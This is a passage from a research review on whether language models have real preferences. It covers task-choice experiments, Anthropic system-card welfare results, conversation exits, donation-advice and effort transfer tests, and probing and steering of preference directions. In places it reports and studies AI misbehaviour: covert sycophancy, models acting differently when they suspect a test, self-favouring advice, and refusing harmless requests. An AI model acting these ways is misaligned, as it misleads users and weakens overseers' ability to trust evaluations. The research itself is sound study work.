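It is less certain that this preference is sycophancy. A tactful person who could answer only one of two strangers might skip the one who wouldn't like the answer, but still be honest with anyone who asked her directly. People who ask a chatbot an awkward question don't usually offer it an easier alternative. Questions with unwelcome answers may also be harder to answer well, and none of the 15 features measures this directly. To show that the preference harms users, researchers would have to give models only the awkward question and check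 whether their answers become vaguer or less honest.

### Consistency and position bias

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, which OpenAI assembled to test models on professional work in nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest in the models' preferences, and real estate ranked lowest. Models agreed less about sectors than they had about categories of questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

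The models performed less of the task after these choices than after the others, because the researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money. The models did not know about this limit, so it could not have affected their choices. The prompt may have affected them, though, because it mentioned reference files that the model would receive later. Some models may have avoided tasks that depended on files they couldn't see, and such tasks may be more common in some sectors than in others.

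More capable models were more consistent, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for described outcomes. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But position bias also produces cycles, because the researchers asked about each pair only once, in a random order. A model that always picked the first option would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random.

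Excluding the six models with strong position bias weakened the correlation for the Quora questions to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, excluding seven models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. Including all the models is reasonable for predicting how coherent a model's choices will be. But the results don't show that capable models have more coherent preferences between tasks, since a weak model could have a stable ranking and still produce cycles because of position bias.

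The weakening may also come partly from having fewer models left, with a narrower range of capability. The strength of preferences, calculated after removing the effect of position, did rise with capability in both experiments (correlations of 0.51 and 0.55). But reasoning complicates all of these comparisons, because the six models excluded from the Quora analysis all ran without reasoning and most of the strongest models used it. The trend could therefore partly reflect time to compare the options. Researchers could check this by running the same model with and without reasoning.

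### Whether the task matters to the model

Wang and colleagues call their design incentive-compatible, but it is only if the model cares which task it gets. If the model doesn't care, its choice could come from a learned association, such as the one between long lists of conversions and people wanting to avoid them.

Requiring models to perform the task they choose removes one objection to hypothetical choices, but it doesn't show that the choice matters to them. The researchers could have tested whether having to do the task makes a difference by asking for only a choice in half of the trials. If the models chose differently when they had to do the work, the consequence would matter to them in some way. If their choices stayed the same, it could mean either that they didn't care or that their hypothetical answers were already accurate.

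A stronger test would let the model switch tasks partway through. In the experiment, the model named its choice on the first line, before converting any temperatures. A researcher could interrupt after 20 conversions and offer a creative task instead, perhaps in exchange for some extra work. If models accepted more often when more conversions remained, and less often when the swap required more extra work, this would be hard to explain as a reaction to the word "convert" in the original prompt.

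The design has a clearer advantage when models suspect they are being tested, because they can't easily tell which task would look good. This advantage doesn't hold for every comparison, since a model can guess that it should avoid obscene questions.

### Preferences that nobody trained

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Companies want assistants that do tedious work without complaint, and they have little reason to reward essays about stillness or an aversion to real estate. The researchers compare the results to individual people's private preferences.

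But before post-training, a model learns from text that people wrote. People often write that sorting long lists is boring and that they dread giving unwelcome news, and a model that imitates them would avoid the same things. This could explain why an assistant trained to be helpful still avoids tedious tasks.

The preference for contemplative subjects is harder to explain as imitation, because most people with free time don't write about silence. Imitation could still produce it if the model is portraying a thoughtful AI, or if its training text includes the writing of earlier chatbots. Post-training could also have produced it by accident, for example if raters tended to reward a reflective tone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare, so they can't tell which preferences existed before post-training. They also attribute covert sycophancy to training on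 human ratings, which would make it a side effect of post-training.

### Statements and movement in a virtual environment

*AI Revealed Preferences* did not separately ask the models which tasks they liked. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, the philosopher Leonard Dung and Valen Tagliabue asked models about their preferences, then compared the answers with how the same models moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. They also added costs and rewards to see whether these changed the models' behaviour.

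The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their behaviour, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. The questions closely matched the behaviour, which probably strengthened the correlation, as it does in studies of people's attitudes.

We would expect a genuine preference to produce such agreement, but a model could also produce it by consistently portraying a character. The test is more convincing if the model can't see its earlier statements when it acts. Tagliabue and Dung also found that altering the prompts changed the models' responses. They concluded that preference satisfaction could in principle measure welfare in some current systems, but they were unsure whether their own methods had measured it.

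### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic included a section on task preferences in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in 2025, and has continued the tests with later models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest predictors of whether models chose a task were its helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks of any model tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

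Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two tests. In the first, the researchers generated families of tasks that varied in a single respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. This isolates a feature better than labelling existing questions does, because questions that share one feature often share others. In the second, the model chose between pairs from 3,640 realistic tasks over 50 rounds, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results.

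Mythos 5.1 preferred tasks that called for invention, had high stakes or left it some freedom over the outcome. It slightly preferred harder tasks but tended to avoid the hardest. Its favourites included questions about AI alignment and its own nature, urgent mathematical problems, and urgent requests for personal help. It ranked sabotage, harassment and misinformation lowest, much as all earlier Claude models did.

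We can learn little about the origin of preferences from the aversion to harmful tasks, because Anthropic deliberately trains for it. The preference for invention is more informative, and it is consistent with the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues found in models from several companies. Some preferences also differ between closely related models. Mythos 5, for example, liked inventing languages, but Mythos 5.1 did not. If these differences are larger than chance, human text alone probably doesn't explain them, since the models presumably learned from much of the same text.

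Wang and colleagues treat the cards' results as revealed preferences. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic describes only the choice between tasks and doesn't say that the model then performed the one it picked, so the Mythos 5.1 results are closer to scenario choices than to performed choices.

Anthropic also asked models to choose between a change to their own circumstances and a benefit to users. The changes included being able to end conversations and being told about harmful mistakes the model had made. Mythos 5.1 chose the change over greater helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 almost never chose the change when the alternative was preventing harm that was more than trivial.

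These percentages could easily mislead readers about what the model wants for itself. In 71% of the answers where Mythos 5.1 picked a change to its circumstances over helpfulness, its reasoning mentioned that the change might also benefit users. Excluding those answers lowered the rate from 25% to 13%. A model that wants to hear about its mistakes so that it can serve people better is still choosing helpfulness, though indirectly. The stated reasons also may not be the real ones, since post-training gives a model plenty of practice at explaining its choices in terms of users' interests.

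Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found few surprises in the welfare assessment.

### Models in real conversations

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the options. Conversations with users show what models do when nobody is trying to measure their preferences. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations and sorted them into a hierarchy. Many of these values depended on the subject. For example, Claude emphasised historical accuracy when users asked about controversial events, and healthy boundaries when they wanted relationship advice.

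Claude expresses these values in its replies, but that doesn't show it would give up anything for them. Almost any competent adviser would mention boundaries to someone with an intrusive parent. A count of expressed values therefore depends heavily on what users ask about. If more students used Claude for history homework next year, historical accuracy would appear more often in the count even if the model stayed the same.

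Anthropic has also used an automated tool to grade the emotional tone of Claude's replies. In about 20,000 conversations with Mythos 5.1 on its chat service, the tone was neutral in 74.5%, positive in 24.0% and negative in 1.5%. Failed tasks accounted for 90% of the negative conversations. Abusive users accounted for 8%, or about one in 800 of all conversations. Experiments that offer models a choice between poetry and sabotage mostly test situations that are rare in actual use. An assistant that has made a mistake is expected to apologise, so a negative tone after a failure may reflect politeness more than a preference.

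Leaving a conversation is a more direct sign of preference than tone. Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users as a last resort. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 said it wanted this ability, and described it more as a minimal form of control over its situation than as relief from distress. Anthropic could compare such statements with how often the model leaves and after what kind of abuse. Departures would still be hard to interpret, because a model that ends an abusive conversation is also doing what Anthropic intended.

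*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Fish and Sleight, 2025) had a range of models continue conversations taken from real use and gave them a way to leave. Many of the models left some of these conversations. The researchers sorted the cases into types and used them to build BailBench, a set of test prompts.

They also found many cases in which a model left the conversation without refusing the request. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that a model dislikes a task. Leaving without refusing is harder to explain as a result of that training. It could still be a response to the offer of an exit, because a model that reads about an exit may infer that someone expects it to leave. A control would be to offer the exit in many pleasant conversations and measure how often models leave those.

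Another advantage of observing ordinary conversations, rather than running experiments, is that they give a model less reason to suspect a test, though some models may suspect one anyway. This matters if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, which use simulated situations. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour.

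Researchers who only observe conversations can't hold the situation constant. People choose which model to use and what to ask it, and they react to its replies. If one model leaves more conversations than another, it may be less tolerant, or it may attract ruder users. An operator's instructions can also change a model's behaviour without appearing in the conversation the user sees.

Ensign and colleagues had different models continue the same real conversation, which solves part of this problem. But the earlier replies may come from a different model, so a model might leave a conversation that it would have steered somewhere else from the start. Companies could avoid this by keeping each model in its own conversations and randomly varying one detail, such as whether it can leave immediately or only after one more reply.

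## Whether preferences carry over to advice and effort

A transfer test measures a preference in one task and checks whether it predicts behaviour in a different one. If a model picks one charity over another only because of word associations in the choice question, the pattern should disappear when the model isn't asked to choose. A preference for the charity should also affect other tasks, for example how well the model works when the charity stands to benefit.

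To tell a preference from a learned association, the two tasks must be different enough that the association alone would not explain the results on both. A model that has read a lot of praise for a charity will probably rank it highly and also recommend it, because both answers are opinions about the charity. But that praise has no obvious way to improve a translation whose only connection to the charity is that a sponsor will donate to it.

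Researchers also have to run the tasks in separate conversations, because a model with its earlier answers in context may just match them. If the behaviour doesn't change, they need to show that something else can change it.

### Donation advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a test of this kind on five leading models from two companies, which they don't name. They asked each model to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, in all 2,556 pairs. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. In every model, this ranking correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking from the pairwise comparisons.

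In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

These correlations are less impressive because the researchers measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and the answer more or less implies where a donation should go. Advice about pairs of entities matched preferences about pairs at least as well as the two preference measures matched each other. The numbers of entities differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that asking for advice changed the answers very little.

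Refusals bear slightly less directly on the original question. The models often declined to recommend either entity, so the researchers repeated the request up to 100 times until they got an answer. Less-preferred entities needed more attempts in all five models, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Refusals were especially common when a model ranked both entities low.

A preference could explain this, but so could safety training, if the low-ranked entities were also more controversial. The reasons the models gave for refusing partly fit the safety-training explanation. Three models cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter.

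### Accuracy when a cause stands to benefit

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models did better work for entities they preferred. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A user said she was in a competition and would donate the prize to a particular entity if the model answered correctly. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities.

Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred (−0.24, and −0.29 on a second set of questions), and two showed no clear relationship. Even the model with the strongest correlation got 88.9% of the questions right for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its favourites, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points.

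A correlation of 0.64 is possible with such a small effect because the researchers used the same questions for every entity, which removes most of the noise. They could therefore detect very small influences, including some unrelated to preference. For instance, the name of a controversial group might slightly distract a model, whether or not the model has a preference about who gets the money.

On longer tasks, in which models used tools to research questions or solve computer security puzzles, the researchers compared each model's results for its five favourite entities with those for its five least favourite. They found no significant differences, but each model made only 1,325 attempts per group on the research questions. If it solved about half of them and the attempts were independent, the difference in success rates between the two groups would have a standard error of about 2 percentage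 points, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

### Promising models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested effort more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, whose experiments *Do LLMs Have Desires?* summarises. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they first fitted utilities to forced choices. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between political policies and between saving different numbers of people or animals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

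The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the resulting texts without seeing the promises.

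Keeping the task the same matters because a model that says it likes a task may just be predicting that it will do the task well. Here, the outcome was the only reason to write a better essay.

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also made three other changes to the prompts:

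| Difference between the prompts | Text counted as the winner | Win rate, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less-preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | With the instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

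The instruction to "use the maximum care and effort available to you" significantly improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none. The 76.8% therefore shows that the models could write better texts and that the judges could tell the difference.

The texts themselves changed in the same way. When told to try hard, models wrote incident reports that were 66 words longer on average and proposed more concrete actions. Promising a preferred outcome instead of a less-preferred one changed the length by less than 2 words. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so the 76.8% may partly reflect length. But a model that wanted to win could also have written longer texts.

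### Why the promises made no difference

On the writing tasks, the models were not already doing their best. The instruction to try hard produced better work than a prompt that already promised to fund a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, so the models were not making their full effort even for a good cause. This also addresses the concern that, if extra effort has no downside for a model, one that cared even a little about both outcomes would do its best for each, and the comparison would show no difference.

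Unlike essays, scores on standard benchmarks may not improve with extra effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't raise scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. If the same is true of the tasks that Slama and colleagues used, the models couldn't have done better for a favourite entity, though they could still have done worse for one they disliked. The results on those tasks are therefore weaker evidence about motivation than the essays are.

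The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real, just as other models may have doubted the threats of shutdown in the points games. Ackerman is sceptical of this explanation because harmful outcomes did affect quality in the same kind of prompt, and because the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The rarity of expressed suspicion is some evidence against the explanation. The effect of harmful outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might react to any mention of them, even one it thought was fictional.

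To avoid this problem, researchers could tell a model that a good essay will earn it a creative task next and a poor one will earn it 40 temperature conversions, and then follow through. The models that Wang and colleagues tested mostly avoided tedious work when they had the choice. If they wrote no better when a good essay would spare them that work, disbelief in the offer would be a less plausible explanation, at least once a model had seen the researchers keep their word a few times.

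Training could also have taught the models to work equally well for every cause. Developers want an assistant to write equally good essays whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness overrides preferences in this way. The models could still have preferences, just as a surgeon may like some patients more than others and operate equally well on all of them. The poorer work for harmful outcomes also fits this explanation, because developers train models to make an exception for harm.

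The simplest explanation is that the models have no motive to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. On this view, a model can work out which outcome is better when someone asks, but the answer plays no part in anything else it does. Current models would behave in much the same way under this explanation and the previous one. The two explanations predict different behavior when training for helpfulness is weaker, or when it isn't clear what being helpful requires, because only a suppressed preference could then start to affect the work. For this reason, Slama and colleagues suggest varying the amount of helpfulness training. Nobody has run Zhou and Ackerman's test on base models, although Ackerman doubts that base models would be any better at acting on their preferences.

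The simplest explanation fits less well in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, where the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces a similar exception to the political policies, where models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked very low. A national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty ranked near the bottom. A real dislike of these policies might have affected the models' effort, or the policies might have triggered the same trained caution that harmful outcomes do. Across the whole range, a larger gap in utility did not reliably lead to more wins.

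For these seven models, the experiments are good evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals the models will pursue unprompted. They don't show that the models have no preferences. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't test the strongest models available.

### Advice as a second way of asking

Preferences may carry over to advice but not to effort because giving advice requires the model to evaluate the options. When a user asks where to donate, the model has to judge the charities, and whatever shaped its ranking of them will also shape its reply. Translating a document for a charity doesn't require judging the charity, so the ranking could affect the translation only if something in the model linked the quality of its work to the outcome for the charity.

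A learned association can therefore pass a test based on advice, as long as it is tied to the charity and not to the wording of one question. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations. The transfer to advice still rules out an association tied only to the wording of one question.

Asking a model for advice may only repeat the original question about positive impact. To test this, a researcher can give the user priorities of her own. In an August 2026 version of their study, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities either match the model's preferences or conflict with them. The conflicting cases are the informative ones. If a user says she cares most about animals, but the model ranks medical research higher and steers her towards a medical charity, it is giving its own ranking some weight against her wishes. Answering the original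 question never required this.

### An assigned identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, followed a preference from simple word associations to advice with apparent consequences. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The task adapts the idea behind the Implicit Association Test to text.

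On the companies' own websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names. But GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers reached it through the interface for developers, which doesn't automatically tell the model what it is. They then added one line to the prompt that gave it an identity, true or false:

| What GPT-4o had been told | Words sorted in favour of GPT over Gemini |
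|---|---|
| The website's usual instructions | 98% |
| Nothing about its identity | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% |

A fixed association between "GPT" and praise can't explain this reversal. Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models associate whatever they take themselves to be with good things. The same happened with a made-up model, Kingo, which they can't have read about.

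The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and a medical chatbot. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot a safety rating of 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. Across all the vignettes, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. Most of the differences were below a quarter of a point, but they could still affect which of two similar candidates is chosen.

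This design is stronger than that of the donation study, which only correlates preferences with advice, because the researchers changed the supposed cause, a single line about identity, and the advice changed with it. However, the advice may well reflect an association rather than a preference, as Lehr and colleagues' own description of the link between "self" and "good" suggests. Associations don't always carry over to decisions, though. Lehr and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o strongly associates men with jobs that men mostly do, yet doesn't systematically favour men when selecting candidates for them. Developers have presumably worked much harder to prevent sexism in hiring than favouritism towards chatbots.

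It is also unclear whether this preference belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. A model told that it is Gemini may be writing what a character called Gemini would say. Lehr and colleagues argue against this explanation because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect. But a model can play a Gemini that favors itself while believing it is fair, as people often do when they judge their own work. In another experiment, models with no assigned identity still paired words like "me" with pleasant words. The alternatives included phrases such as "not me", though, and models may pair negations with unpleasant words for reasons unrelated to the self.

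None of these experiments measured effort. A researcher could ask a model to find faults in two similar programs, one of which supposedly runs on that model, and count how many it finds in each. A difference in the counts would be harder to explain as imitation than a biased rating.

### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Models' descriptions of their own character carry over even less well than their rankings. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about self-control and the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. The models also did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and willingness to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict,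 compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers also told models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. A persona can evidently change how a model describes itself without changing the corresponding behaviour.

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so these questionnaires may have been the wrong tool. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the specific behaviour the study would measure, such as whether they intended to turn over cards cautiously in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others. This is similar to what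 researchers find in people, but the Big Five traits still predicted almost nothing.

Most of this agreement disappeared when models made the statements and showed the behaviour in separate conversations. It disappeared for giving in to others, partly remained for honesty, and remained most for implicit bias. But in the shared conversation, the link for implicit bias had been reversed, with models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias giving more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a statement might predict behaviour: something stable in the model may produce both, or the model may read its own statement and follow it. Only the first can carry over to a new conversation. Slama and colleagues asked for preferences and advice separately, so their correlations can't come from a model rereading its own answers.

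Another possible explanation for the gap is that human personality traits don't suit chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He compared 25 models' answers with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was 0.09. Because the ratings were noisy, even a perfect questionnaire would have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise explains only part of the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

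Self-descriptions matched behaviour best for wordiness, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that could still be chance. The comparison is also between models, not within a single one. The self-descriptions were also inconsistent with each other. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models ranked in an unrelated order.

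## Representations of preference inside the model

If a model's descriptions of itself predict its behaviour poorly, researchers can look at its internal activity while it chooses. They try to find an evaluative representation, which encodes that an option is good and not just what it is about, and to show that this representation causes the choice.

### Reading preferences from activations

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma 3 27B, the open model that Gilg and colleagues tested most thoroughly, has 62 layers, with 5,376 activations per token in each.

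A linear probe turns such a list into one score. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.2, the score is 0.7. A researcher picks the weights that bring the scores closest to a known quantity, such as how much the model likes each task. Together, the weights form a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the score.

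Gilg and colleagues had Gemma and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then recorded the activations at the end of each request, before the model had written anything. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from these activations, adjusted it on another 1,000 and tested it on the last 1,000.

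For Gemma, the probe's predictions on the test tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87. A probe could achieve this by recognising topics, for example by giving every coding task a high score. The researchers therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation fell only to 0.83. For Qwen, it fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

The probe could still rely on descriptive features that tasks in different topics share, such as difficulty. To test how well a task's text alone predicts the utilities, the researchers trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises what a text is about. This baseline predicted the utilities less well, especially for unseen topics. But the encoder had only 8 billion parameters, so Gemma and Qwen may just have represented the tasks in more detail. The original probe's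 better predictions are therefore only modest evidence that it detects how the model values a task.

### When the task stays the same

If a probe detects only what a task is about, its score for that task should stay the same when the model's preference changes. Gilg and colleagues tested this by telling models "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". On tasks about cheese, the resulting changes in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the models' choices.

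Mentioning cheese in the prompt might be enough to change a cheese task's score, so a stricter test used a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied. Both versions mentioned TED talks on AI, but the character was fascinated by them in one and found them painfully dull in the other. When the researchers compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A simple link between words seems unlikely to explain this, though the model could have inferred from the biography what the character would like.

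The researchers also gave the models an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a reply that did what each request asked. The table shows the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one on Gemma:

| Character | Probe on the model | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
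| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The probe's rating reversed, while the baseline still favoured the harmless version. A third character, who claimed to have an inner life, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so adding a persona was not enough to cause the reversal. The baseline also moved more than two points towards zero, which suggests the text accounts for part of the shift.

The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the reply. When they read it at the end of the request, the gap shrank in both models but did not reverse. This is a serious limitation, because helping with a harmful request fits an evil character better than helping with a harmless one. The score after the reply may therefore reflect how well the reply fits the character rather than how much the character likes the task.

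### Changing a choice from inside

A model can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined probes for truthful and deceptive answers and found that many of the features the probes relied on did not drive the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends combining probes with steering, which means changing the activations and measuring whether the output changes.

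Gilg and colleagues tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. In layer 23, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other, changing the activations by at most 6% of their typical size. As they moved from subtracting the direction to adding it for a given task, the model's rate of choosing that task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

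The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, which would matter for a small effect but can hardly explain a swing of 98 percentage points. The choice of layer matters more, since steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, and an earlier report from the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had found only a weak effect.

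The steering result shows that the direction can control a choice, but the model may not normally depend on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. They think the model spreads its choice over many directions, so that losing one makes little difference. They also found other directions that predicted the utilities, though not on new topics, and they do not claim that theirs is unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that common steering methods do not establish whether a direction is unique.

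So far, the causal evidence comes from one model, Gemma. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, and making the steering up to 40 times stronger did not help much. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction.

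Steering may also push a model into states that ordinary text rarely produces. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on welfare-like states and finds that they were weaker when they arose naturally than when researchers produced them by steering.

Another of Gilg and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by copying activations that Gemma produced itself. They showed it the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. The copied activations might encode either the position of the preferred task or the task itself. In one set of prompts, copying flipped the choice 84% of the time, and 75% of the time after the researchers renamed the options. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the rate fell to 31%.

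So the copied activations held some information about position but more about which task the model had picked. This is good evidence that the choice is already in the activations before the model starts to write. It doesn't show that the model chose by rating the tasks, because a choice made on any other basis would also appear in the activations.

### One direction and several characters

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the default Assistant's choices, so it might predict the Assistant's preferences even when the model was playing another character. To test this, they compared the Assistant with six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character.

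When the researchers applied the probe trained on the Assistant to the evil character's activations, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with that character's utilities. The Assistant's utilities correlated with the evil character's at −0.15, so a probe that captured only the Assistant's preferences should have done about as badly. Probes beat the equivalent baseline for all 42 pairings of a training character with a different test character. Steering along the Assistant's direction also changed the other characters' choices, on average from about 5% to about 95%.

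The characters therefore seem to share part of the machinery for representing preferences, but the sharing is limited. When a probe trained on one of the six characters was used to predict another's preferences, its predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.67) than with those of the other character (0.43).

Gilg and colleagues looked for a single set of preferences behind all the characters by checking whether the probes' errors leaned towards the Assistant's preferences, whichever two characters were involved. The Assistant did not stand out. After accounting for the two characters involved, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and resembled two other characters' preferences about as much as the Assistant's. This is evidence against the idea that the Assistant's preferences underlie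 every other character's. It is weaker evidence against an underlying agent whose preferences resemble none of the seven characters'.

Results were mixed for characters created by training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, neither the assistant's probe nor the sadist's could predict the other character's preferences (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). The two experiments differed in the model, the character and the training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

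In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas". They now claim only that some preference information transfers between personas, which fits the results better. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly found that models represent a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas. A probe may therefore become less accurate as a model moves away from the default assistant persona.

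### Liking a task or doing what the prompt asks

Another possible explanation for these results is that the direction tracks how far the model complies with its persona prompt. It would then respond the same way to a character who likes harm and to a model obeying an instruction to act evil.

In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character go against its prompt. The evil character chose the harmless task when they steered towards it. If the direction meant "follow the prompt", strengthening it should have pushed the character towards the harmful task in every pair. Steering still worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, with choices ranging from 10% to 90% instead of 6% to 94%.

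Gilg and colleagues' other arguments vary in strength. The characters trained into Llama had no persona prompt to comply with, which is useful evidence. Some prompts gave the model conflicting tastes, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's scores still followed the model's choices, even though the prompt didn't state which taste should take priority. They also point out that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, but accept that this is an argument rather than evidence, since compliance could still correlate with what the Assistant prefers.

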